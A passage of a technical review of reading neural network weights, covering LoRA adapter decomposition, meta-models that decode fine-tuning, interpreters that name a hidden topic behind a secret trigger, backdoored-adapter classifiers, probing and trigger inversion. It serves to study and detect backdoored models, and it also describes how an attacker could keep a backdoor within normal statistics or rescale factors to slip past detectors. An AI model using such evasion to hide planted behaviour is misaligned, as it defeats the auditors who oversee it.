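This makes large model zoos affordable. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained each rank-1 adapter for a model with four billion weights in about 29 seconds on one processor, for about 1.6 cents. A zoo of 4,760 such adapters costs less than $80, not counting the training text.

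A small adapter can change a model a great deal. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems. The model has 32 billion weights, and the adapter has less than 0.03% as many. On three benchmarks, the adapter produced 73% to 90% of the improvement that came from fine-tuning every weight. The 73% is based on few problems. It comes from a mathematics competition where the original model scored 23%, the model with the adapter 50%, and the fully fine-tuned model 60%, which correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30. Ward and colleagues interpreted the adapter by running the model and recording when each part of the adapter became active, rather than by reading its weights alone.

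The examiner needs the exact reference model to compute the weight difference, and anything that model already contained cancels out. If someone planted a backdoor before fine-tuning, the difference may show no trace of it.

### One update, endlessly many pairs of matrices

An adapter file contains $B$ and $A$, but only their product affects the model, and many pairs have the same product. Take a rank-1 adapter with

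$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $B$ by any non-zero number and dividing $A$ by the same number leaves their product unchanged. If that number is 10, the original and rescaled adapters, written as flat lists, are (2, 1, 3, −1) and (20, 10, 0.3, −0.1), about 20 units apart. The list (2, 1, 3, 1) is only 2 units from the original, but the second column of its update is (2, 1) instead of (−2, −1).

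Higher ranks allow even more freedom. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$, the pair $(BG,\ G^{-1}A)$ has the same product, $BA$. With $r = 8$, $G$ has 64 free entries for every matrix the adapter modifies.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this freedom before any learning takes place. Their method rewrites each update as a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

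Each term has an input direction $v_k$, an output direction $u_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$, called a singular value. When the layer receives an input $h$, the term multiplies the component of $h$ along $v_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and adds that much of $u_k$ to the layer's output.

Computing the SVD of the full matrix would be slow, so W2T works on the thin ones. It first applies a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of length 1 and a small square matrix of coefficients:

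$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_A R_A, \qquad BA = Q_B\,\big(R_B R_A^{\top}\big)\,Q_A^{\top}.$$

The matrix in brackets is only $r \times r$. If its SVD is $\hat U \Sigma \hat V^{\top}$, then the columns of $Q_B \hat U$ and $Q_A \hat V$ are the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ for the whole update. In a timing test, this method took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct method.

In the example, $B$ has length $\sqrt5$ and $A$ has length $\sqrt{10}$, so $\sigma = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, with $u \approx (0.89, 0.45)$ and $v \approx (0.95, -0.32)$. Starting from (20, 10) and (0.3, −0.1) gives the same $\sigma$, $u$ and $v$. Reversing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the product unchanged, so W2T fixes the signs by a rule. If two singular values are equal, their directions also remain ambiguous, but exact equality should be rare in trained adapters.

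A transformer then processes the terms as tokens. It combines the terms for each modified matrix, giving more weight to those with larger singular values, and then combines the matrices into one embedding for the whole adapter.

### What W2T decodes, and how well

Han, Neri and colleagues tested the embeddings on three kinds of problem. The first was naming attributes of the training data. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they trained 10,177 adapters on pictures of one celebrity each and 11,788 on one bird photograph each. They also trained 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each on one short text labelled with emotions.

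They also predicted the accuracy of 10,000 Llama adapters, all trained on the science questions of the ARC-Easy dataset but with different settings. They tested whether an encoder trained only to predict that accuracy could retrieve adapters for the same task as a given adapter, from a gallery of 1,296 adapters for four other datasets. The retrieval score is 1 if the ten most similar adapters are all for the right task.

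Three of the baselines (a fully connected network, a CNN and a ViT) take the raw numbers in $B$ and $A$ as input. GLNet, an earlier system, has equivariant layers designed for the LoRA symmetry.

| Encoder | Faces (AUC) | Birds (AUC) | Emotions (AUC) | Accuracy: average error in points | Accuracy: rank correlation | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of raw weights, no training | – | – | – | – | – | 0.36 |
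| Fully connected network | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| CNN | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ViT | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLNet | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| W2T | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

On faces, encoders that read the raw numbers do little better than guessing, while both methods that handle the symmetry reach 0.90. This tie suggests that handling the symmetry matters more here than W2T's particular design. When the researchers removed the SVD from W2T, its scores fell close to those of the raw-number encoders. On its own, that result would be weaker evidence that the symmetry matters, because the SVD also sorts the terms by strength and separates direction from size, and both could help a transformer.

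W2T has a high AUC on faces, but it predicts some attributes poorly. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, is 0.75 when calculated over all decisions together but only 0.50 when calculated for each of the 40 attributes and then averaged. Rare attributes probably account for much of the gap. W2T is 98% accurate at predicting whether the celebrity is male.

The language results are weaker. An AUC of 0.61 for emotions is better than chance but of little use for deciding what an adapter had learned. Training on one short text may leave only a weak signal in the weights, particularly since the learning rate varied up to sixtyfold between adapters.

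Predictions of accuracy are much better. W2T's average error is 0.32 points, while the reported errors and correlations imply that accuracy varied across adapters with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. However, the adapters differed in learning rate and number of epochs, and there is no baseline that predicts accuracy from those settings. W2T may be measuring how much training an adapter received, much as predictors for small CNNs could partly rely on the training settings.

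The retrieval average combines very different results across tasks. W2T scores 0.99 for ARC-Challenge, which contains harder science questions of the same kind as its training task, and 0.88 for programming problems. It scores only 0.25 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is about what random selection would achieve with four equally common tasks. The score also rises with the number of examples the query adapter was trained on, from 0.43 for one example to 0.72 for 256.

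In one test, the W2T encoder transferred from one reference model to another. After training on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reached an AUC of 0.892 on adapters for version 1.5, almost the same as an encoder trained on version 1.5 adapters. The two versions are closely related, so the result does not suggest that an encoder trained on Llama adapters could read adapters for an unrelated model.

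### Training a model to describe its own change

A classifier can only predict the property it was trained to predict. Goel and colleagues define a more general task, WeightDiffQA, in which a method is given a language model $M$, a fine-tuned version $M'$ and a question in ordinary English about how they differ, and must answer in English.

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses two adapters for different purposes. One contains the fine-tuning under examination. The other is an interpreter adapter $I$, which the researchers attach on top of the first so that the model answers questions about what the fine-tuning did. To train the interpreter, they make many fine-tuned models $M_1, \dots, M_n$ with known answers $y_i$ to a question $q_i$. They then adjust $I$ to make the right answers as probable as possible:

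$$\min_I\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus I}\big(y_i \mid q_i\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. The fine-tuned models stay fixed and the same interpreter must work for all of them. In the experiments, every model in a collection received the same question.

In the main experiment, each fine-tuned model had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, and a secret trigger. The trigger was a prompt that opened with "Your SEP code is" and a six-digit number beginning with three particular digits. When those digits were right, the model referred to its topic in its answers. With the wrong digits or no code, it answered normally, because training penalised any departure from the original model's answers.

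Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these models with rank-1 adapters, each trained on a different topic. They trained the interpreter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?", without the trigger. Another language model rated how closely each answer matched the true topic, from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, the researchers also tested a method that doesn't use the interpreter. They asked each fine-tuned model 20 ordinary questions, with and without the trigger, and had a separate language model guess the topic from the answers.

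| Model | 20 questions, no trigger | 20 questions, with trigger | Interpreter, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On three of the five models, the interpreter did about as well as an examiner who already knew the trigger. An automated investigator that could ask the original and fine-tuned models 20 questions of its own did worse than the 20 fixed questions, and on Qwen3-4B, allowing it 100 questions did not help much.

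The test is a little easier than "unseen topics" suggests. The 100 test topics include Quantum Mechanics, Quantum Simulation, Quantum Themed Literature and Quantum Theory in Philosophy, so the 4,660 training topics probably include some that are closely related to many of them. The interpreter also needed many examples. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 2.32 with 36 training models, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165.

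### Higher ranks, full fine-tuning and other triggers

An interpreter trained only on rank-1 adapters worked equally well on higher ranks. From rank 2 to rank 64, the average score stayed between 4.54 and 4.79 on Qwen3-4B and between 4.80 and 4.88 on Gemma3-4B. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the score fell to 4.58 on Gemma3-4B and to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43 of the 100 answers received the lowest mark.

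Part of the fall may come from a weaker hidden behaviour. When the researchers gave fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models the trigger and asked for their topic, the score was 1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 versions. But asking 20 ordinary questions with the trigger still gave a score of 4.53, so the behaviour was still present.

Changing the trigger mattered much less. When an invisible character replaced the code, the score was 4.66 if the character came at the start of the prompt and 4.58 if it came at a random position.

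Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to report the trigger itself, the three secret digits, but the interpreters got none right in 500 attempts, 100 on each of the five models. Guessing would produce half a correct answer on average over that many attempts. The researchers tentatively suggest that naming the trigger is harder than naming the topic because it requires working backwards through the part of the network that recognises the trigger, while naming the topic only requires activating some version of the behaviour. They compare this to a program that checks a password by its hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The number of possible triggers does not explain the failure, since there are only 1,000 three-digit openings and someone who knew the format could try them all.

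Each interpreter also worked only on the kind of question it was trained to answer. For a second collection, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, and trained a new interpreter to reproduce the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. But the topic interpreter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news interpreter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. These scores are about the same as those with no interpreter.

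The advantage over ordinary testing was modest when nothing was hidden. Asking a news model to write a story and then summarising it as a headline already scored 3.65 on Qwen3-4B and 4.11 on Gemma3-4B.

This method runs the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't read the weights alone. The weight difference affects the answer by changing the model's calculations as it responds to the question. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the interpreter mainly reads the changed weights or the activity they produce. Like weight-based detectors, the method needs neither the trigger nor the original training data.

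### Writing a skill document back from its adapter

In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) try to recover much more text. Developers often give a language model a "skill", a document of a few hundred to a few thousand words on how to do a certain kind of task. To keep prompts short, some developers now convert the document into an adapter that has a similar effect. Swadha and colleagues try to reconstruct the document from the adapter.

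For the main comparison, the researchers used a published hypernetwork that generates adapters directly from documents. Each adapter has rank 8 and contains 21.8 million numbers, about 0.3% as many as Qwen3-8B, the model it modifies. For 37 skills held back from training, a judge model measured how many of the original document's key instructions each recovered document contained. As a control, they repeated each test with another skill's adapter.

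| Method | Runs the adapter? | Key instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the training document closest to the adapter | no | 26.9% | – |
| Write from words found in the weights | no | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Write from those words and 30 retrieved instructions | no | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Learn a direct mapping from weights to text | no | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Executing Writer, with retrieved text | yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |
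| Executing Writer, adapter only | yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |

In the control, the learned mapping does just as well with the wrong adapter, so it is not using the adapter. Its score probably comes from the words and retrieved instructions it also receives. The researchers estimate that the encoded weights contribute about one bit of information to a document of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas identifying one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits.

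The Executing Writer is a second adapter, trained to make the adapted model write out the document. It works much like the interpreter of Goel and colleagues. The skill adapter contributes about 2,000 bits per 1,000 tokens compared with using no adapter.

The absolute percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model scored every method 7 to 21 points higher, although the executing writers stayed ahead. Seven of the 37 skills have near-copies in the training data. Without those seven, copying the closest document recovers only 15.3% of the key instructions, while the executing writers still recover 37% to 40%.

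The weights contain enough information to identify a skill. A purpose-built encoder picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 adapters, without running the adapters.

Even running the adapter helps only if the adapter in some sense stores the document. The researchers trained one set of rank-64 adapters to recite documents word for word, and the writers recovered 90% to 93% of the prose instructions. They trained another set on answers that followed a document, without the document itself. The writers recovered 1% to 2% from these behavioural adapters, less than the 8% they recovered with the wrong adapter. Yet the behavioural adapters provided 47% to 58% of the improvement gained by putting the document in the prompt.

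For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues used an automated investigator, a language-model agent that runs the original and adapted models and writes a skill based on how they differ. In a text-based household game, these skills gave the original model 58% of the adapter's improvement. Skills written using an unrelated adapter gave 48%, because a capable agent can work out much of what a player should do. Having the right adapter made a clear difference when the adapter's behaviour was arbitrary, such as converting commands into configuration files using unusual conventions. In that case, the agent's skills produced exact matches 21% of the time, while skills written from the wrong adapter produced none.

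### Looking up words for the singular vectors

The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ can be useful without a trained meta-model or labelled examples. Swadha and colleagues cite WeightWatch, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan that labels the singular vectors of a weight difference with the largest singular values. These are natural directions to inspect because, for typical inputs of similar size, they allow the largest changes to a layer's output. The same decomposition could also be used to monitor the model. If $v_k \cdot h$ is unusually large while the model processes a prompt, the prompt strongly activates that part of the update.

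One way to label an output direction is to find the words it favours. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score. Applying the same step to $u_k$ gives

$$z_k = W_U\,(\gamma \odot u_k),$$

where $\gamma$ holds the scaling factors of the model's final normalisation layer and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the direction makes more likely, if later layers leave it alone.

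This worked fairly well on the skill adapters after one correction. The updates for different skills were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.88, so Swadha and colleagues first subtracted the average update, which left only 11.6% of the updates' squared size. Of the top 40 words for each adapter, 73% then appeared in its own skill document and 11% in other test documents, compared with 40% and 8% without the subtraction. A score based on these words also distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar other document with an AUC of 0.905 on 537 unseen adapters, which is enough for a rough check of whether an adapter matches its label.

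The same lookup failed to find a hidden rule. For the household game, the researchers trained an ordinary adapter and two that each followed an arbitrary rule. One output "inventory" just before the winning action, and the other output "look" after first picking something up. Each command ranked first for some direction in the adapter trained to output it, but both commands, and most of the game's others, also ranked first for some direction in the ordinary adapter. The lookup therefore could not distinguish the adapters, even after the researchers subtracted the average of the three.

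There are two likely reasons. First, the researchers looked for each word's best rank across layers, directions and signs. With 28 layers, two matrices per layer, up to 16 directions and two signs, each adapter can produce up to 1,792 ranked lists, so a common game command has many chances to come first in one of them. Second, the adapters share a vocabulary. Skills on different subjects use different words, but the hidden rules concern when the model types a common command, and a list of favoured words doesn't show that.

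A similar lookup on the difference between the two models' internal activity did single out the right word for each rule, although the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results. This method also required running both models on 200 game positions.

### Classifiers for backdoored adapters

Detecting a backdoored adapter is a narrower problem than describing one. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five spectral statistics, which summarise an update's singular values and related properties, for each of the four kinds of attention matrix. Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, used these 20 numbers to separate poisoned from benign adapters with 100% accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The test adapters were new to the detector and covered instruction following, reasoning, question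 answering, code and classification.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar result for rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which modify 196 matrices each. Its features include the overall size of $BA$, the relative sizes of $B$ and $A$, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions an update really uses. A common formula for the participation ratio is

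$$\frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}.$$

It equals 16 if all 16 singular values are the same and is close to 1 if a single one dominates. In this experiment, simple measures of size were enough to perfectly separate the backdoored adapters from the clean ones.

The size of $BA$ can also mislead a detector. LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the size partly reflects how long and how fast the adapter trained. If the backdoored adapters trained for more steps or on harder examples than the clean ones, a detector can succeed by measuring the amount of training. It might then flag a harmless adapter that trained for an unusually long time.

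A further weakness of the ratio of $B$ to $A$ is that it depends on the factorisation. In the rank-1 example, the length of $B$ divided by the length of $A$ is 0.71 for the first pair and 71 for the second, though the two adapters do the same thing. An attacker could set this ratio to any value without affecting the backdoor. Doing so would not change statistics based on the product $BA$, but an attacker could still train the backdoor to keep those statistics within the normal range.

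As with detectors for whole networks, the researchers made the backdoors themselves. Harmless adapters on a public hub vary much more in rank, training data and settings than those tested, so false alarms could be more common there.

### Unknown behaviours and frontier-scale models

None of these methods has recovered an unknown behaviour from a frontier-scale model. W2T's language experiments used a model with 3 billion weights, Goel and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion, and Swadha and colleagues read adapters from models with 4 to 8 billion. The backdoor classifiers worked on models with 1.5 to 3 billion. Ward and colleagues used the largest model, with 32 billion weights, but they interpreted its activity rather than its weights. The Weight Oracles of Kabra and colleagues read much smaller networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026)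 reports that the oracles can simulate these networks with up to 99% accuracy.

The behaviours themselves may be a bigger obstacle than size. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted one behaviour per adapter and knew in advance whether it was a favourite topic, a headline or a backdoor. Goel and colleagues point out that fine-tuning in practice often changes many behaviours at once. Their topic interpreter failed on news headlines even though the model was the same and the headlines were not hidden, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a tendency to insert insecure code.

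The adapter for configuration files is a partial exception, because Swadha and colleagues had trained it earlier for a separate project. But they knew what it did, and their agent learned about the adapter by running it.

Many developers also fine-tune all of a model's weights in several stages and release only the final version, so an examiner has no weight difference to read. Even when the earlier model is available, the evidence on full fine-tuning comes from only two models, with 4 billion weights each, and the interpreter did well on only one of them.

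## Reading weights compared with testing inputs and outputs

Anyone who has a network's weights can also run the network, so a meta-model that reads just the weights is worth building only if it beats, or adds to, what an examiner could learn by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compare reading weights to static analysis of software, which examines a program's code, and testing inputs to dynamic analysis, which runs the program on chosen inputs. They point out that dynamic analysis often works better for unknown software, yet few researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks.

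### Testing on labelled examples

The simplest alternative to a meta-model is to run the network on labelled examples it has not seen and count the correct answers. If its true accuracy is $p$, a test on $n$ examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Testing a network with an accuracy of 35% on 1,000 examples estimates that accuracy with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is about the typical error of the best weight-based predictor for the CIFAR-10 networks in the Small CNN Zoo. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. The predictor was trained on 15,000 trained networks, whereas testing needs no other networks and works equally well on a new architecture.

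Testing on ordinary data is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If one ordinary input in a million triggers a hidden behaviour, 10,000 random inputs have only a 1% chance of including an input that does.

### Running the network on learned inputs

An examiner without labelled data can still run the network on inputs made for the purpose. A probing encoder uses a fixed set of such inputs, called probes or queries, and passes the network's outputs to a classifier. If $f$ is the base network, $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the queries and $C$ is the classifier, the prediction is

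$$\hat y = C\big(f(p_1), f(p_2), \dots, f(p_k)\big).$$

During training, researchers adjust $C$ and the queries so that the predictions match the known labels in a model zoo. Reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change its outputs, so a probing encoder is automatically invariant to the symmetries that make weights hard to read.

Kahana and colleagues compared encoders on four collections of networks. The first two contain the picture-storing networks described earlier, which the encoder must classify by digit or type of clothing. The other two, the greyscale CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo and the later CIFAR-10 Wild Park, contain small CNNs that the encoder must rank by their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

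| Encoder | Queries | Digits (accuracy) | Clothing (accuracy) | Small CNN Zoo ($\tau$) | Wild Park ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | none | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph encoder | none | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph encoder with queries | 128 | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing | 128 | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

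Plain probing, which has no access to the weights, matches or beats the weights-only graph encoder on all four collections. On Wild Park, giving the graph encoder 128 queries of its own brings it about level with plain probing, so the weights seem to add little there once the outputs are available. The weights do help on digits, where the graph encoder with queries beats plain probing by 2 points.

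Plain probing learns each query separately. ProbeGen, the researchers' own method, generates all the queries with one shared network, which gives them more structure and reduces overfitting. Comparing it with plain probing exaggerates this advantage, because separately learned queries were no better than random ones. On the clothing pictures, 128 random positions gave 85.6% accuracy and learned positions gave 80.8%. ProbeGen beat the random positions by only about 2 points.

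It may seem odd that artificial images, which have no correct label, can reveal how accurate a classifier is. Part of the explanation is confidence, which researchers can measure by the entropy of the output probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_{10}$:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has an entropy of 2.30, while one that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.50. On Wild Park, the more accurate networks gave more confident outputs, with lower entropy. A classifier that used only the entropy for each query reached a $\tau$ of 0.877, compared with 0.817 for the graph encoder without queries. But the link between confidence and accuracy in this collection is only a correlation, and a network trained to be confident whatever its accuracy could mislead such a classifier.

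Probing also needed less computation. For a batch of 64 networks, ProbeGen took 3.4 billion operations on the Small CNN Zoo and 0.02 billion on the digit networks, compared with 95 billion and 63 billion for the graph encoder. Kahana and colleagues warn that probing would still take a lot of computation for large models, because it runs the whole model several times and computes gradients through it. But only training the queries requires gradients, so an examiner with a finished set can run the model without computing them.

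All four tests favour probing in that the right answer depends only on the function the network computes. In the first two, the function is the picture itself, so 128 queries can directly reveal up to 16% of its 784 pixels. None of the tests involves predicting the optimiser or the initialisation method. Probing requires inputs and outputs to have the same meaning in every network, so it cannot yet compare classifiers built for different sets of classes.

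### Choosing each query from earlier outputs

Choosing each query based on earlier outputs can take far fewer queries than using a fixed list. Suppose a network computes one of 1,024 functions, where function $i$ outputs 1 if the input is at least $i$ and 0 otherwise. Functions $i$ and $i+1$ differ only at input $i$, so a fixed list needs 1,023 queries to distinguish them all. If each query can depend on the earlier outputs, ten are enough, because each one can halve the number of remaining possibilities.

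Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, prove that adaptive queries can be exponentially more efficient than fixed ones in some cases but are no better in the worst case. A backdoor can resemble the worst case. If there are 1,024 candidate functions and function $i$ outputs 1 only for input $i$, each query rules out just one candidate until the right input is found, so even an adaptive examiner may need 1,023 queries.

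To test the idea, Herrmann and colleagues trained two collections of 1,000 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory between steps. In one collection, each network learned to write strings in one of 216 artificial languages, which differ in how many times each letter appears relative to the others. For example, "aabbbcdddd" is correct in one language. In the other collection, each network learned to recognise digits rotated by a particular angle.

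The researchers compressed each network into 16 numbers and trained a second network, the emulator, to imitate the original from those numbers. The table shows the emulator's error on tasks absent from training.

| Encoder | Artificial languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Transformer on weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
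| Equivariant layers | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed queries | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive queries | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Both probing encoders preserve behaviour better than any encoder that takes weights as input. Adaptive queries helped only with the languages, and even there the 95% intervals for fixed and adaptive queries overlap slightly. Adaptive encoders were sometimes unstable during training.

Probing also worked best for identifying a network's task, but the equivariant weight encoder was the most consistent at predicting the digit networks' accuracy, generalisation gap and stage of training. This appears to conflict with Kahana and colleagues' finding that probing predicted accuracy best. One possible reason is that the recurrent collections include nine snapshots of each network, which may again let a weight encoder estimate accuracy from the stage of training.

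### Query-based backdoor detectors

Security researchers had already used learned queries to look for backdoors. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes two such detectors. Both learn from a collection of clean and backdoored networks and don't need the weights or any clean data.

Xu and colleagues optimised their queries and meta-classifier together. They trained the detector on networks with triggers of random shape, size and transparency, and it correctly classified about 90% of backdoored networks and 90% of clean ones. Kolouri and colleagues trained only on square triggers with fixed patterns and reported nearly 100% on both measures. Both detectors also worked on several kinds of trigger not used in training. Building the collection of training networks takes a lot of computation, but checking a new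 network is very fast.

The queries don't have to contain the trigger. A detector can succeed if backdoored networks respond differently from clean ones to other unusual inputs, perhaps because those inputs partly activate the same features as the trigger. This kind of detector would miss a backdoor that responds only to an exact code and otherwise leaves the outputs unchanged.

### Searching for the trigger

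Trigger inversion looks for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. The first method of this kind, Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019), assumes that the trigger sends images of any class to the target class. With such a backdoor, a small change is enough to move any image into that class.

For each class $k$, the method starts with clean images $x_i$ from the other classes and searches for the smallest pattern $v$ that makes the network assign them to $k$:

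$$v_k = \arg\min_v \sum_i L\big(f(x_i^{(v)}),\, k\big) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert.$$

Here $x_i^{(v)}$ is the image with the pattern added, $L$ is the classification loss, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large patterns. The search uses gradients computed through the network, so it is far more efficient than trying random patterns.

The method then checks whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Suppose the patterns for ten classes cover 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 74 pixels. The median is 60.5, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The 9-pixel pattern is 51.5 pixels below the median, more than nine times the median distance, so the method would flag that class as the likely target.

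Trigger inversion recovers a pattern that an examiner can add to new images to see whether the network misclassifies them. A weight-based score can't provide this evidence. The pattern also helps with repair, because a defender can add it to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network further on them. According to Guo and colleagues, this reduced the success rate of attacks to between 0.57% and 5.7% in the Neural Cleanse experiments. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, since a defender can't be certain that no vulnerability remains.

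Neural Cleanse's search time grows with the number of classes. On a face recogniser with 1,286 classes, it averaged 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. It can also miss triggers that violate its assumptions. For some local triggers, the recovered pattern was scattered and far too large, so the target class did not stand out. A backdoor that works only on images of one class doesn't create the general shortcut the method looks for. Later methods handle larger or multiple triggers, and one by Chen and colleagues needs only the network's outputs.

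In the TrojAI competitions, weight analysis was fast but lost accuracy as networks grew. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as slower but more powerful, and call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially for larger models. The rounds differed in their tasks and competing teams, so this broad judgement does not rest on a controlled comparison.

The difference may arise because spreading a backdoor across many weights can hide it from weight analysis, but the trigger must still change the output, and trigger inversion searches for that change. With language models, the enormous number of possible inputs limits this advantage.

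### Reading the network's activity

Running a network also produces activations, the values of its internal neurons for a particular input. The simplest way to read them is to train a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations of one layer. A more flexible method is to use an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert those activations into the oracle's input in place of ordinary tokens.

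The training questions have known answers, such as whether a text is positive or which two tokens come next. Researchers hope the oracle can then answer questions without known answers, such as what goal the other model is pursuing. These answers are hard to check, because an oracle may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the other model's computation.

Activations are easier to work with than weights because there are fewer numbers to read and more examples to train on. If a model's internal state has 4,096 numbers per token, a 100-token prompt produces about 410,000 numbers at each layer, while the model may have billions of weights. A meta-model that reads activations can get a training example from every prompt given to a single model, but one that reads weights gets only one independent example from each training run.

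The main drawback of examining activations is that they depend on the input, so a backdoor may leave no sign until someone supplies the trigger. Artificial Brain Stimulation, a method by Liu and colleagues, partly avoids this by changing the activations directly. It varies the activation of individual neurons and looks for any that raise one class's score whatever the image. It then searches for an input pattern that activates the suspicious neuron. Guo and colleagues report that the method correctly identified about 90% of both backdoored and clean networks. It relies on the backdoor working through a few such neurons, and the computation it needs grows with the total number of neurons.

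### Training weight encoders to preserve behaviour

Weights and outputs can also be combined during training. The autoencoders described earlier learn to rebuild a network's weights as closely as possible, yet the rebuilt networks often perform badly. Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Is Not Enough*, added a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs of the original network $\theta$ and its reconstruction $\hat\theta$ on the same images:

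$$L_B \propto \sum_i \big\lVert f(x_i; \hat\theta) - f(x_i; \theta) \big\rVert^2.$$

For a small reconstruction error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta$, each term is approximately $\lVert J_i \Delta \rVert^2$, where $J_i$ measures how strongly each weight affects the output for image $i$. If an error of 0.1 in one weight changes the output by 1, and the same error in another weight changes it by 0.01, the behavioural loss penalises the first error 10,000 times as much as the second, while the ordinary loss penalises both equally.

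The researchers tested this on three collections of 1,200 small CNNs, each with 10,853 weights. The table gives the accuracy of the best original network and of the best reconstruction among the test networks.

| Dataset | Original | Rebuilt without behavioural loss | Rebuilt with behavioural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.0% | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.1% | 51.2% | 69.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 88.5% | 68.6% | 87.7% |

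The behavioural loss closes nearly all of the gap, but only when combined with the ordinary weight loss. Autoencoders trained on the behavioural loss alone produced reconstructions that agreed with the originals least often. A likely reason is that the approximation above holds only near the original weights, and the ordinary loss keeps the reconstruction close to them.

A reconstruction can also be accurate without being faithful to the original network. Meynent and colleagues found that the autoencoder tended to produce networks that performed better than the originals, perhaps because the collections contained more good networks than bad ones. The behavioural loss covers only the images used as queries, here 256 training images per batch. If a network had a backdoor and none of those images contained the trigger, the autoencoder could lose the backdoor without increasing this loss. Adding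 the behavioural loss only slightly improved predictions of the original networks' properties.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only meta-model | weights and a zoo of similar networks | training the zoo | a prediction or probability | properties and architectures outside the zoo; backdoors spread across many weights |
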